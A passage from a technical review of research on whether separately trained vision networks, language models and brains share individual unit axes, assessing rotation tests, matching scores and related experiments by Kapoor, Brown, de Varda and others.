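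On ImageNet, rotation reduced the match between units in every layer of every network. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these networks converge on particular axes as well as on a geometry, and note that Khosla and colleagues had earlier found a similar result.

The CIFAR-100 results are weaker. In at least one layer of ResNet50, the random rotation raised the score, by between 0.01 and 0.03 when calculated from the ranges. A change of that size could easily be luck, because the procedure as described uses one rotation per layer and the score varies a little from one rotation to the next. If the correlations of matched pairs have a spread of about 0.2, their average over 64 channels varies by roughly 0.2/√64, or 0.025. So the native axes of that layer may be no better than random ones, but the result doesn't suggest that they are worse.

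The two datasets differ more in the rotated scores than in the native ones. The lowest native scores are similar, at 0.20 to 0.29 on ImageNet and 0.25 to 0.28 on CIFAR-100. After rotation, the lowest scores are 0.14 to 0.18 on ImageNet but 0.22 to 0.24 on CIFAR-100. The figures would look much the same whether a harder task produces more strongly shared axes, as Yamins and Nayebi would predict, or random axes happen to match better in the CIFAR-100 networks.

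The preference for native axes doesn't seem to require training with labels. Kapoor and colleagues also trained two ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with Momentum Contrast (MoCo), a method that trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture without using labels. Rotation reduced the mean permutation score across layers by 14.87 per cent. The paper gives ranges rather than means for the networks trained with labels, so we can't tell whether training without labels weakens the preference.

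### Why random axes match so well

The first section's idealised layer has 768 independent features of equal variance. If two networks with such a layer had identical native axes, randomly rotating one of them would cut the permutation score from 1 to about 0.13 or less, because the best of *d* rotated axes has a correlation of at most about √(2 ln *d* / *d*) with any one feature. All the rotated scores in the table are higher than that, and some are above 0.7.

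This is partly because many convolutional layers are narrower. For 64 channels, a common width for early layers, the same formula gives 0.36. For the 512 channels of ResNet18's last layers, it gives 0.16, about the same as that network's lowest rotated score on ImageNet.

Unequal variance across directions can explain a score of 0.7, which is too high to result from the layer's width alone. If the activations of a layer with 768 units varied along only ten directions, equally strongly, every unit would be a mixture of the same ten signals, and so would every axis after a random rotation. With 768 of these mixtures both before and after the rotation, close matches would be easy to find. A rotated axis would typically have a correlation of about 0.8 with its best-matching original unit, or slightly less if each unit could be matched only once. With a hundred equally strong directions, the correlation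 would drop to about 0.3.

A high permutation score by itself is therefore poor evidence of shared axes. If a few directions hold most of the variance and two networks share those directions, their units will match fairly well whatever the axes are. The rotation test corrects for this by comparing the score with the one obtained after a random rotation, which benefits equally from the shared directions. A small gap between the two scores may mean that the native axes are nearly arbitrary, or that they are meaningful in the many directions that have little variance and hardly affect the score.

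A gap can also be too large. ReLU outputs are never negative, so if all units respond more strongly to, say, high-contrast pictures, they will all be positively correlated. Suppose every unit in both networks is the sum of one common signal and its own independent noise, with equal variance. No unit in A then has a particular counterpart in B, yet any pairing gives a correlation of 0.5. Rotating A gives about half of its axes a negative share of the common signal. Reordering the axes can't flip these signs, so positive and negative correlations cancel and the score falls to about zero. The gap is therefore about 0.5, even though the networks share no individual units.

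This extreme case doesn't resemble a trained network, in which some units plainly respond to different things. But a milder version could account for part of the gap wherever researchers measure activations after a ReLU. Matching on the absolute correlation, as de Varda and colleagues do, removes most of the problem. In the example, this would raise the rotated score from zero to 0.37. Pairing the unrotated units at random would be another useful control. If random pairs scored almost as well as the best pairs, the match would come from a signal common to all units.

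### Shared geometry during training

To find out when networks become alike, Kapoor and colleagues also computed the Procrustes score between pairs of convolutional networks before training and after each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training images). Most of the increase came in the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The score changed little in the earliest layers, and even fell slightly in some, because an untrained convolutional layer near the input already computes something close to a linear function of the image.

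Kapoor and colleagues also compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones, in case two networks looked alike after one epoch only because they were at the same stage of the same learning path. Most of the similarity again arose in the first epoch, and the MoCo networks showed the same pattern. They interpret these results to mean that shared image statistics and the biases of the architecture drive convergence, and that the final solution to the task matters much less. This interpretation contradicts the idea, which Yamins and Nayebi later turned into theorems, that networks converge because hard tasks have few solutions.

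But the first epoch on ImageNet covers about 1.28 million pictures, enough for a network to learn a good deal about the task. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine when in the first epoch the convergence happens, and that their measures may miss subtler changes later.

More importantly for the question of axes, the Procrustes score does not depend on them. If B's axes in the curve-and-fur layer started at 45 degrees to A's and turned during training until they lined up, the Procrustes score would stay at 1 while the permutation score rose from 0.71 to 1. Two networks could therefore share the same geometry in the first epoch but come to share axes much later, or never. Measuring the rotation gap at successive epochs would show when shared axes appear. This would require no new training, because Kapoor and colleagues saved the weights of their convolutional networks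 after every epoch.

The same limitation applies to their tests on unusual images. They showed ImageNet-trained networks 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and images with inverted colours. The Procrustes score stayed about the same in early layers and dropped in later ones, most sharply on the sets that the networks classified worst. This shows that the shared geometry of late layers depends on familiar input, but it remains open whether the shared axes do too.

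Their comparisons between architectures are more informative about units, because they used soft matching as well as the Procrustes score. By both measures, layers at similar relative depths resembled each other most. But without a rotated baseline, we can't tell how much of a soft-matching score random axes would also achieve. The same is true of the permutation scores they computed for Pythia, a family of small language models, using different seeds and two model sizes, because that procedure included no rotation.

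### The vision transformer

For transformers, Kapoor and colleagues trained several copies of ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with patches of 16 by 16 pixels) from different random seeds, again using ImageNet and CIFAR-100. At each layer they took the vector of the CLS token, on the grounds that it gathers information from all the patches and avoids having to combine many patch tokens into one score.

Many of the results for vision transformers resembled those for convolutional networks. Agreement fell with depth and, except at the input embedding, did not increase systematically after the first epoch. The Procrustes score stayed close to the linear one. Unlike in convolutional networks, however, the permutation scores on native and rotated axes were statistically indistinguishable at every layer on both datasets. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that vision transformers "do not develop consistent, shared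 axes of representation across training seeds".

They suggest that the ReLU forces convolutional networks to keep their axes, whereas vision transformers can rotate theirs because they use the GELU and often have no nonlinearity at the penultimate layer. By the earlier symmetry argument, the GELU fixes the axes of the units it acts on just as firmly as the ReLU does. But it doesn't act on the coordinates of the CLS token, so they may well be right that the missing nonlinearity allows rotation there.

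The residual stream's scores stayed approximately constant after the rotation, so its native axes are not as distinctive as those of the ImageNet-trained VGG19, where every layer lost at least 30 per cent of its score. Theus and colleagues likewise found that they had to rotate the residual stream to merge vision transformers, because reordering it was not enough. They used different models and a completely different measurement.

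The result is much weaker evidence about transformers in general. Kapoor and colleagues compared ReLU channels with residual coordinates, so they changed the architecture and the kind of unit at the same time. We would expect the same result if transformers had no shared axes anywhere, or if they shared their MLP hidden units while the residual stream was free to rotate. Only a test of the hidden units can distinguish these two explanations, and Kapoor and colleagues didn't run one. It would be easy to run on the networks they already had, using the same assignment algorithm to pair the hidden units in each block.

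The same matrices process the CLS token and the patch tokens, so both use the same 768 axes, and the CLS token's axes can't be rotated separately. This limits how much the choice of token matters. Still, the CLS token could vary mainly along a few directions that happen to be spread over many coordinates, while patch tokens vary more along individual coordinates. A patch token would also be more comparable to the convolutional measurements, since both describe one place in an image, while the CLS token summarises the whole image.

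Reading each convolutional channel at a single pixel is probably harmless. It could lower the scores if a channel detects the same thing in both networks but with a slight shift, because the centre values would then agree less than the full maps. However, when Kapoor and colleagues repeated the ImageNet comparison with a randomly chosen pixel, all three scores followed the same pattern across layers. The native and rotated scores also come from the same pixels, so the choice of pixel can't easily create a gap between them.

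Training is a bigger concern. The transformers trained for 25 epochs with 32 images per update, while the convolutional networks trained for 80 epochs on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-100. For the transformers, 25 epochs is about a million updates on ImageNet but only about 39,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. The paper doesn't report the transformers' accuracy, so readers can't judge how well they had learned either task. If shared axes emerge late in training, it may have ended too early for them to appear. The paper also doesn't name the optimiser, which could itself favour some residual axes.

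Kapoor and colleagues don't report enough to tell how small a gap their test could have detected. "Statistically indistinguishable" depends on the amount of data and on the test, but they specify neither the number of transformer seeds nor the statistical test, and they give no interval for the size of the gap. Where their plots have error bars for networks trained on the same data, the bars usually show variation across the five subsets of images. This variation measures how stable the score is for one pair of networks, not how much the score would differ for another pair.

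A more sensitive test would take little computation. With 768 coordinates and the same spread of 0.2 as before, the average score would vary by only about 0.007 from one rotation to another. A few hundred random rotations of the same layer would then show whether the native score lies outside the range that random axes produce, even if it is only 0.02 above the average. Repeating this for several pairs of seeds would show whether the difference is consistent. Without such a test, the transformer result is compatible with a slight preference for the native axes, like the one de Varda and colleagues find in language models.

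A zero gap is also uninformative where two networks share little geometry. If even the best rotation aligned them poorly, which the Procrustes score would show, no set of axes could match well, and the native and rotated scores would be equally low. To put all layers on one scale, the rotation gap could be divided by the difference between the Procrustes score and the rotated permutation score. The result would be 0 for arbitrary axes and 1 for axes that match as well as the best rotation allows. For example, two layers that both scored 0.40 after rotation and 0.45 on their native axes would have the same gap, but the result would be 0.125 if the Procrustes score were 0.80 and 0.5 if it were 0.50. Because agreement falls with depth in the vision transformers, the deepest layers have the least room for a gap, and a null result there is weaker evidence than one in the early layers.

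## Other matching studies of vision networks and the brain

Ten years before Kapoor and colleagues' rotation test, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched the units of separately trained networks in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different random starts. All four classified ImageNet photographs with similar accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. For each convolutional layer, they then looked for the one-to-one pairing of channels between networks that gave the highest total correlation on the validation images.

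| Convolutional layer | Channels | Channels with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Some first-layer channels had nearly perfect counterparts, but others had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their best match, even when several channels could share a partner. Matching by mutual information, which also captures relationships that correlation misses, gave much the same pairs.

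A channel in one network can lack a counterpart in another even when both networks represent the same thing. Li and colleagues imagine one network that uses six channels for human faces and another that uses five. One-to-one matching then pairs the leftover channel with an almost unrelated one.

To look for such cases, Li and colleagues predicted each channel of one network from a weighted sum of the other's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, the predictions used an average of 4.7 of the 96 channels and had a loss of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, they used an average of 2.5 of the 256 channels and had a loss of 0.392, compared with 0.372. When the penalty was strong enough to remove almost all the weights, the loss was about 0.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the first two layers contain both units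 that recur individually and small groups of units that recur only as a group.

They could not extend this conclusion to the deeper layers, where even the unpenalised predictions were poor, with losses between 0.43 and 0.48. The networks may really differ there, but the fitting procedure was probably also at fault, because a mild penalty lowered the loss in all five layers. On the images used for fitting, a fully fitted map without a penalty should do no worse than a penalised one.

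Li and colleagues didn't rotate either network, so their figures lack a baseline. The best of 96 random axes would reach a correlation of about 0.31 with a given feature, and the best of 384 about 0.18, by the formula in the previous section. A correlation above 0.5 is therefore higher than the layer's width alone can explain. But if a layer's activations vary mainly along a few directions, random axes could also match that well, and a few channels would be enough to predict almost any other.

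### Rotated and untrained baselines

*Soft Matching Distance* added a rotated baseline for two smaller convolutional networks, ResNet20 and VGG16, and varied the amount of rotation. A random rotation Q turns the space by various angles in many separate planes, and Q^α turns each plane by a fraction α of its angle. If Q turns the curve-and-fur layer by 45 degrees, Q^0.5 turns it by 22.5 degrees. The layer's permutation score with its unrotated copy is 1 before any rotation, 0.92 at 22.5 degrees and 0.71 at 45 degrees. If two networks' axes were unrelated, rotating one network's axes should not systematically change the score between them.

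For pairs of ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the score declined gradually as α rose from 0 to 1, in both an early and a late layer. The same happened when ResNet20 was paired with VGG16, and when one network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. So the native axes matched better than both slightly rotated axes and random ones.

Brown and colleagues also studied ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 but reached a much more sceptical conclusion. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks with random weights matched better, unit for unit, than two trained networks did. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence against convergence on shared units.

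However, an untrained network is a poor baseline for this question. Its activations may well vary along fewer directions than a trained network's, and units that all mix the same few signals are easy to pair. If this explains the untrained networks' high score, rotating one of them should barely change the score. In that case, training could lower the permutation score while making the native axes less arbitrary, because the units become more varied and each has fewer plausible matches.

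Brown and colleagues also found that a smaller loss barrier between two networks may not mean their units are more alike, which is a reason for caution about experiments that merge networks. Earlier researchers had found that the barrier, after reordering the units of one network, shrinks as the networks get wider, which looked like evidence that wide networks have nearly the same units. But when Brown and colleagues widened ResNet20, the barrier fell even though, as the first section noted, the match between units hardly changed. The barrier also fell when they didn't reorder the units, and even averaging a trained network with a random one did less damage at greater widths.

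Wide networks therefore seem to tolerate noise better, and a network with unrelated units can act as noise. This weakens the evidence that Theus and colleagues' merged vision transformers provide for matching MLP hidden units. Width does not explain why rotating the residual stream worked better than permuting it, since they compared the two at the same width.

### Sharing the early layers

An axis can matter to one network without recurring in another. In Brown and colleagues' retraining experiment from the first section, the error rose even when they rotated and froze only one layer at a time, and it rose more for deeper layers. So random axes make a network worse, but more than one set of axes may work well. For instance, one network might have separate units for curves and fur, and another might have units for furry curves and smooth curves. A random mixture of hundreds of features would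 probably be less useful to the next layer than any of these units.

Brown and colleagues then investigated what would make two networks learn the same axes. They trained a network A, copied its first few blocks into a new network B, froze those blocks, and trained the rest of B from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks significantly raised the match between units, both in ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet.

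They also tested whether the networks were interchangeable by passing the activations from A's lower layers directly to B's upper layers. Nothing translates between the two networks, so this works well only if each coordinate means roughly the same thing in both. Freezing two blocks also reduced the resulting error.

The symmetry of the residual stream may explain why this works in a transformer. Any rotation of the stream has to be the same in every block, so the blocks copied from A fix the axes on which B's later blocks receive their input. Two transformers trained entirely separately share no copied blocks, which would explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no preference for the native axes.

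Some of the improvement is automatic, though, because the residual stream carries the frozen blocks' output to later layers, so A and B share that part of every later vector, coordinate by coordinate. Matching only what the later blocks add would show whether new features also end up on the same axes.

Sharing axes in this way does not make them meaningful either. Suppose we rotated the whole residual stream of A, adjusting its weights to keep its output the same, and then copied its first blocks into B. B would presumably end up with the rotated axes just as readily. The early layers may therefore determine which axes a transformer uses, even if other axes would have worked equally well.

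The effect does not require a linear residual stream. Brown and colleagues modified ResNet20 by removing the nonlinearity that normally follows each addition, which made its running vector more like a transformer's. Freezing early layers had largely the same effect in both versions. Making the network four or eight times wider improved the handover from A's lower layers to B's upper layers, but made little difference to how well A's and B's units matched.

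### Shared axes in brains and their possible uses

Neuroscientists face a similar question because two people's brains could represent the same information with differently tuned neurons. Khosla and colleagues looked for privileged axes in several kinds of recordings from different brain systems, and in convolutional networks trained on images or other natural stimuli. They found axes that were consistent across individuals and across networks with different architectures and learning objectives. The axes in brain systems also agreed with those in networks trained on the same kind of input.

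The agreement with networks narrows down the possible explanations for selectivity in the brain. Parts of the human visual cortex respond selectively to faces, places or food. The importance of these things to people could explain this selectivity in the brain, but not in a network trained to classify photographs. If the network's axes resemble those in the brain, something about the images or the computation must favour them.

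Khosla and colleagues report that the privileged axes reduce the number of active neurons and the wiring needed downstream, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The curve-and-fur layer illustrates the first two benefits. A bent pipe activates one unit on the native axes but both units after a 45-degree rotation. A downstream cell that responds only to fur needs one connection on the native axes and two on the rotated ones. In a layer of 768 units with one feature per unit, that cell would need one connection before a random rotation and nearly 768 after it.

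These benefits could explain why evolution or learning in a brain would favour certain axes, since active neurons use energy and connections take up space. They explain less about artificial networks, because ordinary training does not penalise each connection a network uses. Applying the activation function to each unit separately is a more likely cause in those networks.

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether privileged axes help such a network perform its task. They trained 180 convolutional networks for 20 epochs to classify CIFAR-10 images. Of these, 100 were based on AlexNet and 80 on a smaller design called MyrtleCNN. Alongside the usual classification objective, each network had a second objective that made one of its layers either as similar or as different as possible to the same layer of a reference network, as measured by soft matching.

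For every layer, the networks trained towards the reference classified images more accurately than those trained away from it (p < 0.0001), and the difference grew with depth. Srivastava and colleagues see this as support for the hypothesis that privileged axes help performance when a network has nonlinear activation functions.

But a network can become less similar to the reference either by representing the same information on different axes or by representing different information. The reference presumably represents information useful for the task, so avoiding that information could reduce accuracy even if the choice of axes made no difference. Training a network towards the reference also gives it some information about a solution that already works.

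Training networks towards a randomly rotated copy of the reference layer would remove both problems. The copy would contain the same information and have the same geometry, so any remaining difference in accuracy would come from the axes. If the axes matter because of the activation function, the difference should disappear in a layer that isn't followed by a unit-wise function.

Brown and colleagues' retraining experiment is closer to this control, because their rotation preserved the layer's information and geometry up to the ReLU. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that axes affect performance in convolutional networks, but neither experiment tested the residual stream of a transformer.

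### Comparing transformers with the brain

*Soft Matching Distance* also compared convolutional networks and vision transformers with the human brain. It used functional MRI scans of four people who each viewed 1,000 photographs three times. The networks were ResNet50, AlexNet, ViT-B/16 and a hybrid that feeds the output of a ResNet50 into a transformer, all trained on ImageNet. The scans covered three pathways of the visual cortex: the ventral stream, which researchers associate with recognising objects, and the lateral and dorsal streams, which they associate more with actions and social perception.

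When a weighted sum of a network's units was used to predict each point in the brain, the three streams ranked similarly for all the networks, and the networks were hard to tell apart. Soft matching separated the networks, with the convolutional networks matching the ventral stream better than the transformers did. It also showed that every network matched the ventral stream better than the other two streams.

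This comparison uses each network's penultimate representation, so it has the same problem as Kapoor and colleagues' comparison. The representation comes from a ReLU in AlexNet and ResNet50, but in a standard vision transformer it is the final CLS vector, whose coordinates belong to the residual stream. The result therefore doesn't confirm that convolutional networks have more natural axes than transformers.

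Soft matching cannot reverse the sign of a coordinate, which could also put the transformers at a disadvantage. If some photographs produce stronger responses nearly everywhere in the visual cortex, many ReLU outputs may also rise for those photographs, while about half of a CLS vector's coordinates might fall because they have no preferred sign. Researchers could measure how much of the difference comes from the axes by rotating each network and matching it to the brain again using absolute correlations.

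An fMRI scan measures blood flow in small volumes called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons, so it doesn't measure individual neurons either. If neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, as in the face-selective areas, a voxel's signal can reflect their shared tuning. Otherwise the signal averages over different tunings, and a match with a voxel gives little information about any one neuron's axis.

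The direction of a comparison matters too. *Soft Matching Distance* gives an example with two three-unit networks, X and Y, whose units are unrelated, and a larger network, Z, that contains copies of all six. Matching each unit of X to its best partner in Z gives a score of 1, and so does matching Y to Z in the same way. Soft matching has to use all of Z's units and gives both pairs a score of 0.5. One-way matching can therefore make a wide network appear to contain everything in a brain simply because the network has many units.

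SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* describes an experiment on this asymmetry by Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and their team at York University. They compared vision models with neurons in the primate brain, using 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images. The models' features predicted the neurons' responses fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the features less well. Neurons from two different brains did not show the same imbalance. The features that corresponded to the brain also predicted behaviour better. A network may therefore share some axes with a brain and still have many units with no counterpart in it.

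### Families of vision models

In *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 models trained on ImageNet. The models included ordinary convolutional networks, vision transformers, ConvNeXt, and Swin, a transformer design that borrows some features of convolutional networks. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, and asked which similarity measures best separated the families.

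They summarised the separation as d′, which subtracts the average similarity between families from the average similarity within families, then divides the result by the typical spread of the similarities. The table below gives the results for four of the measures on ImageNet.

| Measure | What it allows or compares | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Compares distances between images | 3.95 |
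| Soft matching | Pairs units, with shared partners if needed | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Allows any rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Allows any linear map | 2.09 |

Among the three measures that map one model onto another, those that allow more flexible maps separate model families less strongly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the tuning of individual units is specific to a family, whereas models from different families share more of their linearly readable information.

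The first row complicates this conclusion, because representational similarity analysis ignores the axes yet separates the families best. The families must therefore differ in geometry. That difference also lowers the soft-matching score, because units cannot match perfectly when no rotation aligns the two representations. Without rotated baselines for each pair of models, we can't tell how much of soft matching's 3.59 comes from the axes.

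When Wu and colleagues combined the results of their measures, training sometimes mattered more than architecture. Convolutional networks trained without labels grouped with vision transformers trained without labels, rather than with convolutional networks trained with labels. ConvNeXt and Swin grouped with masked autoencoders, which are transformers that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Most of the measures are unaffected by rotation, so this grouping provides little direct evidence about axes, but it is a reason not to generalise from one training method to all vision transformers.

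### Vision transformers with different training

Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, found a similar effect of training with a test that does depend on axes. They tested whether a few of a network's native units can provide most of its ability to predict one person's brain responses. The networks were AlexNet, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and vision transformers with 16- and 32-pixel patches.

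They first predicted each voxel's fMRI response from all of a network's units and noted how much weight each unit received. They then kept only the units with the largest weights, refitted the prediction, and tested it on new images. They repeated this for different percentages of units. Finally, they ran the same procedure on randomly rotated axes and on the principal components, which are rotated axes chosen so that the first few capture as much of the variance as possible.

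Rotating the axes does not change the prediction when all of them are included, but it can change it a lot when only a few are. If one coordinate carries a signal that predicts the brain well, keeping that coordinate preserves the signal, whereas a random rotation spreads it over hundreds of axes. Robinson and Bonner divided the native axes' advantage over random axes by the principal components' advantage over random axes. For example, if the correlation were 0.30 with a few native axes, 0.20 with as many random axes and 0.40 with as many principal components, the ratio would be one half.

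In some vision transformers, the native axes did as well as the principal components. The comparison used layer outputs with no activation function acting on them, so the architecture gives no reason to expect privileged axes. Among vision transformers of the same design, the results favored native axes more strongly in those trained without labels, or by matching images with captions (a method called CLIP), than in those trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

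Kapoor and colleagues' null result may not hold for vision transformers trained in other ways, because theirs learned from labelled images. But the two tests also measure different things, since two transformers could each concentrate the information that predicts brain responses in a few coordinates without those coordinates matching between them. Robinson and Bonner's result is therefore evidence of privileged axes within a network, but does not show whether the same axes recur across networks.

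The native axes could also do well because a few coordinates have much more variance than the rest. Principal components concentrate variance by design, so the native axes of a network with a few very large coordinates would resemble them in that way. Robinson and Bonner mention such coordinates and suggest that the optimiser may produce them because it adjusts each weight separately. Repeating the test without the largest coordinates would show whether the preference extends to the others.

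Their error bars come from ten random rotations, so they show how much the result depends on the choice of rotation but not how much it varies between people. Data from more people would help establish the link with the brain. Testing whether the axes recur would instead require at least two transformers trained without labels from different random starts. Researchers could then run Kapoor and colleagues' rotation test on them unchanged.

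## The same test on language models

Language models show a small preference for their native axes in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues ran a version of the rotation test on 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers from the GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The other three are Mamba models, which update a running state as they process text and use no attention.

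The targets were other language models, the brain responses of people reading, and linguistic features such as grammaticality. For the comparisons with models and brains, de Varda and colleagues used 627 sentences and averaged each sentence's token vectors into one vector. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because their vectors were orders of magnitude larger than the others and inflated the results. Including the first token would add its vector, divided by the number of tokens, to the average. If that vector is nearly the same in every sentence, the coordinates where it is largest would mainly track sentence length and could match well between models without carrying any meaning.

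For each unit of the target, they chose the coordinate with the highest absolute correlation on one set of sentences, then measured that pair's correlation on held-back sentences. Several target units could share a coordinate. Holding sentences back was essential because the best of 768 unrelated coordinates would reach a correlation of about 0.17 by luck on the about 376 sentences they used to choose partners in the comparison between models. They repeated the matching after ten random rotations of the model's axes, each applied in steps from slight to complete.

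### Small gaps for every target

| Target | Drop in score after full rotation | Models or pairs that favour native axes |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct inflection of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects, not gems) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
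| Perceptual ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

In every comparison between models, de Varda and colleagues paired Pythia-160M with either one of the 11 other models or a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The average score fell from 0.27 on native axes to 0.25 after a full rotation. The two Pythia-160M models matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score about as much as it lowered the other pairs' scores. So the preference for native axes doesn't seem to require two models of the same design.

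When all 12 pairs point the same way, the statistical test gives p = 0.0005, the smallest value possible with 12 pairs. But the test treats the pairs as independent, and these all share one model and often come from the same families, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

The gap also may not show that the two models share axes. Suppose one coordinate of model A tracks only sentence length, while length slightly influences every coordinate of model B. Hundreds of B's coordinates could then have the same partner in A. Rotating A would spread the length signal over all its axes and lower the score, even if B's axes were arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues also swapped the two models' roles, but in each direction they rotated only the model that supplied the partners. Rotating the other model instead would test whether its axes matter too.

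The brain comparison used fMRI recordings from the language areas of eight people in one experiment and six in the other. Rotation lowered the score by about 17 per cent in one (from 0.065 to 0.054) and 27 per cent in the other (from 0.071 to 0.052). The scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. But with responses averaged over about three sessions, a perfect predictor could score roughly 0.5, so a single coordinate captures only a small part of the predictable signal in a voxel's response.

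The linguistic features test content instead of recurrence. The grammaticality sentences covered 12 constructions, and the gap was significant in eight. It tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement than for rules that depend only on sentence structure, such as which noun "herself" can refer to. de Varda and colleagues also measured the gap for each target at four depths in the models. The average gap was positive in all 32 combinations of target and depth, and significant in 28.

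### The best possible axes

de Varda and colleagues then used gradient descent to find the rotation with the highest matching score. Its scores on new data were much higher than the native ones for other models and for linguistic features. On the features they ranged from 0.59 for category membership to 0.78 for grammaticality. The native axes are therefore only partially canonical, better than random but far from the best available.

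The brain's native axes come closer to the optimal score. Across all language-responsive voxels, the random, native and optimal scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. In both experiments, the native score is about 35 per cent of the way from random to optimal.

The ceiling for a linguistic feature is less informative than it looks. If the target is a single label, the best rotation only has to align one axis with the direction that best predicts the label, which amounts to fitting an ordinary linear predictor to all the coordinates. An optimal score above the native one then means that many coordinates together predict grammaticality better than any single coordinate does, which would be true of most representations.

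de Varda and colleagues considered a related objection, that each feature gets its own optimal rotation while the native axes have to serve all the features at once. They fitted one rotation jointly to all 16 feature tasks, and no task's score changed by more than 0.015. But these tasks involve only 23 labels and ratings, and even the narrowest of the models have 768 coordinates. One rotation can give each label its own axis as long as the directions that predict the labels are close to right angles. The comparison between models is a stricter test, because every coordinate of the other model needs a partner, and there too the native axes fell well short of the best rotation in all 12 cases.

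### Sparser readouts

A feature might depend on a few native coordinates even if no single coordinate represents it well. To test this, de Varda and colleagues predicted each feature from all of a layer's coordinates with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. They computed the kurtosis of the weights. If ten of 768 coordinates had equal weights and the rest had zero, the kurtosis would be about 75. Randomly rotating the coordinates would make the weights nearly Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3.

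In every model, the weights were more concentrated on the native axes than on rotated ones, both for labels such as grammaticality and for the word ratings. Since rotation makes almost any set of weights look Gaussian, even mild concentration passes this test. The researchers also fitted the weights by regression, so the weights don't show which coordinates the model's later layers use. De Varda and colleagues suggest that sparse readouts keep different computations from interfering, but acknowledge that they did not test this.

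### Growth during training

The preference for native axes develops mostly during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models from different seeds at 29 points in training, for five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Before training, the average gap was 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the last step, 143,000, the average was 0.014, and the gap had grown in all five sizes. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens, and the gap was still growing when training ended.

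In all but the smallest size, the native, rotated and optimal scores peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, fell, and then partly recovered, while the gap between native and rotated kept growing slowly. The scores may have peaked early because the activations still varied along only a few directions, so almost any axes matched well. In the two largest sizes, the similarity of the overall geometry kept rising even as the matching scores fell.

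The models' predictions go through a similar sequence. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of models trained from different seeds converge sharply, diverge sharply, and then slowly converge again. Small models never reconverge. The two patterns may be related, but predictions don't depend on the choice of axes, so they can't explain the growing gap.

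This late growth also helps with a question Kapoor and colleagues left open in their study of convolutional networks. Most of the shared geometry in those networks appeared in the first epoch. In language models, at least, shared geometry and a preference for particular axes can develop at quite different times.

### A random rotation between seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to contradict these results. McCann took nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds, computed the rotation that best maps one model's residual stream onto another's, and concluded that this rotation was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. Yet Pythia-70M is one of the five model sizes in which de Varda and colleagues found a gap of at least 0.009 at the end of training.

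Much of McCann's evidence could not have revealed shared axes. For example, the fitted rotations were on average 31.99 from the identity matrix, and a random rotation of 512 coordinates would be about 32.00 away. But a permutation that moves every coordinate is also exactly 32 away, and it would mean that the two models had identical units in a different order. The angles of the rotations are also compatible with a permutation, as they were in the experiments on merging vision transformers.

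McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, on one model and applied it to the others. It failed in most layers until McCann rotated the other models' activations. It would also have failed if the models had differed only in the order of their units.

The distance to the nearest permutation is more relevant, and it averaged 29.6, about 7 per cent less than the distance to the identity. McCann attributes the reduction to picking the best of many permutations. In a random rotation of this size, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.134, which puts the nearest permutation at least 29.8 away. The observed distance is slightly smaller, as it would be if native axes matched a little better than chance. However, the difference would disappear if the procedure allowed sign changes and let coordinates share partners.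 Running the same procedure on simulated random rotations would show whether the native axes really match better than chance.

A fitted rotation can look random even when there is a gap of 0.01 or 0.02. The two studies are therefore compatible if residual axes are mostly arbitrary but slightly privileged.

### Recurring units inside the MLP

The evidence of recurrence is clearer for MLP hidden units, where the activation function fixes the axes. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues introduced a measure of recurrence that takes a unit's highest correlation with any unit of another model and subtracts its highest correlation with any axis of a randomly rotated version of the same layer. They found that the recurring units often had a recognisable meaning.

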